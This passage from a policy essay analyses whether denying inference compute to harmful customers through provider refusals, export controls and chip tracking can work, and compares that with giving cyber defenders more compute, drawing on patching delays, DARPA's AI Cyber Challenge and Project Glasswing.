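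Separate copies of a model, unlike the chips in a training run, exchange little or no data, so each server can be in a different building. The servers can also be far from the user. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, which makes no difference to an agent that works for hours. Owners can therefore build where electricity is cheap. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) lists low power prices and good submarine cables among Malaysia's attractions. The sites can also be small, since a hundred servers with eight Blackwell chips apiece together draw about 1.7 megawatts, a fifteenth of what the large training clusters of 2024 needed.

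Older chips remain useful for the same reason. An owner who can't get Blackwell chips can run the same model on more H100s, as long as each server has enough memory for the weights. But older chips are falling behind newer ones faster at inference than their rated speeds suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Inference also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, which H100-equivalents don't measure. The ownership shares above are therefore only a rough guide to who could run the most copies.

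### How many providers would have to refuse

If the five largest owners all refused a customer, the other 29% of the world's computing would still be equivalent to about 2.3 million Blackwell chips. Many of these are not for rent, but even if only a tenth were, a customer who wanted 1,000 chips would need less than half a percent of those available.

To block a customer, every provider big enough to serve it must refuse, so the share that refuses is the wrong measure. The number of such providers depends on the size of the order. A customer who wants one server can go to almost any provider. A thousand chips draw about 2 megawatts, so a firm with a hundredth of CoreWeave's capacity could supply four customers with a thousand chips each. An order for 80,000 chips, or ten thousand servers, would take up a fifth of CoreWeave's capacity, and probably fewer than ten companies in the world could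 fill it. But inference doesn't need to run at one site, so the customer could instead rent 200 servers from each of fifty companies.

If N providers each decide independently, and each refuses a harmful customer with probability q, then

chance that all refuse = q<sup>N</sup>

| Providers (N) | q = 90% | q = 95% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
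| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

With "dozens" of neoclouds besides the large clouds, 50 is a reasonable guess for the number of providers that could fill a medium-sized order. Each would have to catch 98.6% of harmful customers for an even chance that all 50 refuse one. With five providers, each would have to catch 87%. Refusal by every provider is therefore plausible for orders that only a handful of companies can fill, but hopeless for a single server.

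Providers could make refusals more effective by sharing the names of customers they have refused. A customer refused by one provider would then be refused by all, and would have to come back under a new name.

Nvidia could also impose a common rule on many providers. It announced at the end of November 2026 that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If Nvidia can require tracking, it could also require providers to check their customers. It may not want to, because smaller buyers are important to it. Its four or five largest customers account for only about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI.

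### States with their own data centers

None of this applies to a state that runs a model in its own buildings. No foreign provider can refuse it service, and other governments can only limit how many chips it gets.

China is the main case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or 800,000 Blackwell chips. Even at a tenth of the Blackwell throughput assumed earlier, that total could run more than 3 million copies of Large 4 with short inputs, whereas the GTG-1002 espionage campaign may have needed one server.

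Limits on supply could still matter in a contest of scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, a sevenfold difference. If the computing needed for a given task falls by a factor of three to five a year, as estimated earlier, then in 15 to 22 months China could do what the United States can do today, without any new chips. By then the United States would be able to do much more. A supply limit therefore gives a lead of a year or two, which helps in a race but only delays a rival in reaching any given capability.

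### The argument over chips for inference

US export rules originally focused on a chip's speed, which matters most for training. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with those rules. It performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user, so an H20 can do this slightly faster than an H100.

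In April 2025 the US government began to require licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it told the company that it would grant them. Opponents of the sales argued that reasoning models had made inference as important as training, so a chip that was weak at training could still relieve China's shortage. Supporters answered that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and push Chinese developers away from American technology. Both claims can be true, but long-term dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if it is prepared to stop selling them later.

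The same dispute returned with the faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Because an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, that would have increased China's computing by about half.

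The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. The large change in policy therefore had little effect on the number of chips in China, at least up to May.

Chinese manufacturers can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The shortage is especially limiting for inference, which needs memory both to hold the weights and to read them quickly. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips to remain three to four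 years behind Nvidia's.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling usually starts with a legal import. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia receives the chips, relabels them and sends them on to China, as a researcher explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Trade statistics hint at the scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In a statement quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant next to the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate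 that smuggled chips make up a third of China's capacity, though indictments and investigative reports cover fewer than half as many chips as that estimate.

Renting chips abroad is simpler. The Institute for Progress expected remote access to supply about 24% of China's computing by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, iG reports, with three-quarters of the data centers in Southeast Asia. The institute concedes that the amount is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely say who their customers are. If the estimate is right, China would lose about a quarter of its computing if all of this access were cut off. At the rates of progress used above, better algorithms would make up for the loss in two to three months.

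### US rules and bills at the end of 2026

The United States abandoned its most ambitious plan before it took full effect. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and capped the amounts going to many countries. It would also have controlled the export of some model weights, according to Mondaq. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

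Other controls stayed in place. Exporters already needed licenses for shipments to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The interim rule of November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely diversion points. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt for these five countries if their suppliers report monthly.

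The rule's limit on renting, which starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data center that begins to provide more than this to Chinese companies needs a license even if it bought the chips legally years ago, according to National Law Review. Data centers that already provide more have 90 days to get a license, and WilmerHale notes that US-owned ones are not exempt. Earlier guidance was much weaker. It extended license requirements to Chinese companies' foreign branches but did not require data centers to stop using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

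The agency's legal position is uncertain. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the agency now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, although it had not said so expressly. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, but it has not become law. If a court decided that the agency needs such a law to restrict rentals, the November rule could lose its limit on them.

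Congress was close to passing other measures in early December. Party leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act, Eastland reports:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and includes provisions against remote access. Eastland describes the ban as lasting at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one in a version from a few days earlier.
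- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

One way to track a chip is to measure delays. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. In optical fiber, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000 kilometers.

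Tracking would help against smuggling, but not against misuse by a customer who rents a chip that is where it is supposed to be. The Chip Security Act also would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to propose a stricter law requiring every advanced processor to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae. Such a law would come closest to making inference itself a chokepoint, because it would apply to chips after their sale, wherever they are. It would not cover chips made by China, or gaming cards unless Congress included them.

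### Which other governments matter

The United States could do a lot alone, because most of the chips are on its territory and American companies own many of the chips elsewhere. But if 72% of computing is in the United States and 10% is in China, then 18% is in other countries, and a customer who needs a thousand chips would need only a tiny fraction of that.

A government doesn't automatically control chips because they are within its borders or because the company that owns them is based there. Liu and Turobov (2026) make this point about the whole AI supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies hold nine of the supply chain positions that Liu and Turobov recorded, but only one involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while Vietnamese companies hold one. If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company, at least two governments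 have authority over it, and a third has an interest in it.

Malaysia's government could inspect such a building. The United States can threaten Malaysia's supply of new chips, and the November rule relies on that threat. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. This puts pressure on host countries to cooperate against China but gives them little reason to check a fraudster from a country that is not on the list.

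China objects to this approach. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A global system to refuse harmful customers would need China's help, because Chinese cloud companies could otherwise serve the customers that American companies refuse. Controls aimed mainly at Chinese customers make that help less likely.

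International proposals are much less developed than US law. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to take the lead in AI infrastructure. A coalition of democracies could agree on common customer checks, but it would leave out China, which has the second-largest stock of chips. Proposals for verifying a US-Chinese agreement avoid that gap, but those that cover inference depend on keeping the weights inside a few secure data centers, so they would not work once the weights are public.

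### Who could misuse the power to refuse

If a few companies and governments can deny computing to criminals, they can also deny it to competitors, critics and foreign hospitals. This objection is especially strong for open-weight models. Many people value these models because no company can take them away, and control over inference would partly restore companies' ability to do so.

Some chip owners already have a commercial reason to abuse the power to cut off customers. Google competes with Anthropic and rents chips to it. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. Owners could use a rule that required them to cut off dangerous users as an excuse to cut off a competitor.

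Governments can misuse their discretion by sparing a company as well as by refusing it access to chips. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, for months on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. It did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 23, 2026, after the case had become a scandal. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, Global News reports.

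Supporters of control can answer that Amazon can already close an account and the US government can already stop a shipment, whether or not they use these powers against misuse. Legal duties might even restrain them by defining when they may refuse. But new duties would also create customer records and shared blacklists that a later government could use for other purposes. Foster's licensing idea goes further, since whoever issued the licenses could in effect switch off computers in other countries.

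Sastry and colleagues, who favor compute governance, acknowledge that it risks concentrating power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls, reviewing them periodically and adding procedural safeguards. They also suggest requiring several parties to consent to risky training runs. The same requirement could apply to denying compute, so that no single company or ministry could cut off a large customer.

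These safeguards have drawbacks. An exemption for small users protects nearly everyone from interference, but also exempts anyone who can do harm with one server. Requiring several parties to agree takes time, during which a single server can generate more than a billion tokens a day. A provider could suspend a customer immediately and be required to give them written reasons and a quick appeal. That would be manageable for the relatively few customers with a hundred servers or more. For millions of small accounts, providers would probably automate both the refusals and the appeals.

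## Giving defenders more computing instead of denying it to attackers

Refusing chips to harmful customers costs money, intrudes on privacy and gives a few companies and governments power over other people's computing. The cost premise is that refusal is worth these drawbacks. One alternative is to let attackers keep their chips and make sure defenders have more.

Giving defenders more compute fits cybersecurity best. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) bases the idea on AISI's simulated network takeover, where models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. If using more tokens keeps revealing more flaws, he argues, defenders can secure a system by using more tokens to search for them than attackers will. Each attempt with Mythos Preview cost $12,500, and attackers have no reason to spend more than a break-in is worth to them.

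Defenders can also share the cost. When companies that use the same open-source program pay to search it for flaws, one fix protects all of them. Breunig concedes that attackers will also spend more on a widely used program because it is a more valuable target.

### Three conditions

Giving defenders more computing than attackers works only if defenders can search the same code first, fixes reach users before attackers do, and defense can block the harm at all.

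The first condition often seems to hold. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where AI tools found a security flaw and a different researcher then discovered it independently. Attackers who use similar models will probably find many of the same flaws.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that defenders will eventually close a finite set of attacks if every open one has a lasting chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. Their model concerns the defenses of AI systems, but the reasoning applies to other software too. A guarantee of eventual closure is weak, though, because developers keep adding code. Defenders may eventually close every old flaw and still have newer ones open on any given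 day.

### A race for the same flaw

A simple model shows how much a lead in computing is worth. Suppose attackers have a constant chance *a* of finding a particular flaw each day, defenders have a chance *d*, and both chances are proportional to spending. After defenders find the flaw, it takes T days to write a fix and install it. Then

chance that the fix arrives in time = d ÷ (a + d) × e<sup>−aT</sup>

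The first part depends only on the ratio between the two sides' computing. The second depends on how fast attackers search and how long the fix takes, and defenders can't improve it by searching harder.

The table assumes that attackers at full strength need an average of 100 days to find the flaw.

| Computing | No delay | 30 days | 75 days | 491 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equal | 50% | 37% | 24% | 0.4% |
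| Defenders have 10 times as much | 91% | 67% | 43% | 0.7% |
| Defenders have 100 times as much | 99% | 73% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Defenders have 10 times attackers' full strength, and attackers are cut to a tenth | 99% | 96% | 92% | 61% |

With a delay of 75 days, defenders who have ten times the attackers' computing protect users 43% of the time. Another tenfold increase in the defenders' computing would add only four percentage points, while shortening the delay to a week and a half would raise the chance to about 82%.

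The last two rows have the same ratio of computing, 100 to 1, but very different results. Breunig's rule that the bigger spender wins therefore holds only when fixes are quick. When fixes are slow, denying computing to attackers helps much more than giving it to defenders, if it is possible. Cutting attackers' computing to a tenth is a demanding assumption, since one rented server or a few gaming cards may be all they need.

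The model favors defenders in some ways. It covers a single flaw, but attackers may need only one of many. If a program has ten such flaws, defenders with a tenfold lead and instant fixes have a 39% chance of finding all ten first. Attackers can also use a published fix to learn about the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts more attackers the longer it stays open, with discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks for the defense.

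Defenders can slow attackers without restricting their computing. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of file transfers and locking accounts. The paper finds that the chance of a breach is more sensitive to the relative speed of attack and defense than to the number of attacks. Measures like these can therefore compensate for a large increase in attackers' computing.

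### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best public test of automated defense with known costs is a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code for planted flaws and tried to repair them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

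The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. All 11 were in Java programs, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems produced no patches for the six flaws in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial devices.

The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average successful task cost about $152. That figure understates the cost of a repair, because proving that a flaw exists or correctly assessing a bug report also counted as a success. The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched, although seven teams were searching the same code and a single defender could avoid that duplication.

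After the final, DARPA offered the teams bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Companies that run critical infrastructure were harder to help. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission, all obstacles that more chips would not remove.

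### Early access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

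OpenAI runs similar programs. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a scheme that gives defenders stronger capabilities as they pass more checks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that in August the company expanded a program that lets security companies build its cyber models into their products. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI also gives some open-source projects credits to spend on its models, which directly gives defenders more computing.

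These programs found flaws much faster than developers fixed them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and developers released about three fixes a day, so the number of flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Developers had not yet had time to fix some of the most recently reported flaws, and some reports may be false alarms.

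VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only reports that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas Anthropic's count of 629 includes every fix that developers released, even if they never answered the report. The higher count better reflects how many flaws developers have repaired, but it is only 12% of those reported.

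More chips would not have closed this gap. Anthropic had about 32,000 more candidate flaws that it had not reported, and it says that human review limits the pace. Giving one group of defenders more computing also created unpaid work for another. Some open-source developers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

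Companies that repair their own code do much better because they don't have to wait for outside volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

### From patch to installation

A released patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches doesn't measure how many people have installed them. An official from the US health research agency ARPA-H said that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The table above uses 491 days for health care and 75 days, the midpoint of the range, for other sectors. When patching takes 491 days, writing the patch in 45 minutes instead of a day makes little difference.

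*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also notes that, for software in general, installing an update has often taken much longer than developing it, because administrators first have to check that it won't break anything. The paper therefore predicts that AI will help more by speeding up these tests than by writing patches faster. Extra computing for testing could shorten the delay. The systems from DARPA's competition already include tools for checking patches, which could help operators with unusual equipment.

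Software companies now release fixes faster. Hackaday reports that Microsoft published nearly 1,100 in November 2026, up from an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). But every release gives administrators more to test, and a hospital that couldn't keep up with 100 fixes a month will fall further behind.

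Administrators can treat some flaws as more urgent than others. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received a public catalog number in 2026, only about 200 had reached the US government's list of flaws known to be used in attacks. Federal agencies had three days to fix one OpenSSH flaw on the list. An organization that fixes these 200 quickly avoids much of the danger, though a flaw reaches the list only after somebody has used it in an attack.

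VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 cataloged flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and treats this as a sign that the findings matter little. It could also mean that defenders found the flaws before attackers did. The count doesn't show which is true, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

### Harms that defenders' computing can't block

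Biological attacks don't meet the third condition. Even if a model designed a vaccine in an hour, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Computing can help earlier, for instance by screening orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, but screening depends more on every supplier taking part than on having a hundred times the attacker's chips.

Giving defenders more computing can help against some kinds of fraud but not others. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. The bank had both a reason and a chance to stop the payment. Someone who hands over cash or gift cards after weeks of conversation with a scammer may have no such defender, and more computing at the bank would not help them.

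A small organization such as a school may also have nobody to read a report about a flaw, let alone fix it. Attackers don't need to find new flaws there either, because they can exploit old ones whose published fixes were never installed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations with weak defenses, notes that more vulnerabilities already exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If that is right, cheap AI agents could increase the number of attacks without anyone finding another flaw.

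### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defenses should be where attacks arrive, because a model often can't tell whether a task is harmful. These defenses include email filters, safer browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. They work whichever model the attacker used, and also against attackers who used none.

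They oppose nonproliferation for two reasons. Enforcing it would take increasingly harsh measures as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. It also creates a single point of failure, because a society that relies on keeping a model secret may be unprepared if the model leaks. They add that restrictions reduce competition, and that when many products depend on the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them.

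Narayanan and Kapoor cite software testing as a precedent. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders gained more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and had deeper access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet.

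The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan object that Thompson doesn't say where such powers would end. They point out that nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced models.

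Supporters of nonproliferation can cite two concessions by Kapoor and Narayanan. The first is that an attacker can adopt a new model at once, without the slow organizational changes that a hospital has to make. The second is that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organizations to act, and that the US government has so far handled this work poorly. If defenses won't be ready for years, even a few months of restriction may be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, as long as governments use the time to prepare.

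Their argument is persuasive against any plan that depends on keeping capable models scarce, but less so against limits on mass use, because anyone who wants to run a hundred thousand agents is limited by how many data-center chips they can get.

### Whether the two policies compete

Giving defenders more computing hardly competes for chips with denying it to attackers. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Searching a thousand programs as thoroughly would cost up to $20 million, which would rent about 140 chips for a year at the rates assumed earlier. Even ten times as many chips would be a negligible share of the world's stock. Refusing a harmful customer uses no chips and may free some for defenders.

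Denying access to attackers can also deny it to defenders. A filter that blocks attack code also blocks people who test their own networks, and export controls deprive a foreign country's hospitals of chips along with its hackers. Verifying users can reduce the problem. Anthropic lifts some of its safeguards for security professionals who prove what they do, so the same identity check can be used both to refuse attackers and to equip defenders. But small organizations without security staff are the least likely to apply.

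Glasswing combined the two policies by withholding a model and giving defenders a head start with it. The head start was short. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed the simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, in April, though Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts.

A three-month head start can still be enough for defenders who patch quickly. Suppose defenders in the model above have ten times the attackers' computing and begin searching 90 days before them. The chance that fixes arrive in time rises from 43% to 98% if they take 75 days, but only from 0.7% to 1.6% if they take 491 days. A hospital with delays that long would gain far more from cutting them to 75 days, which would raise its chance to 43% even without a head start.
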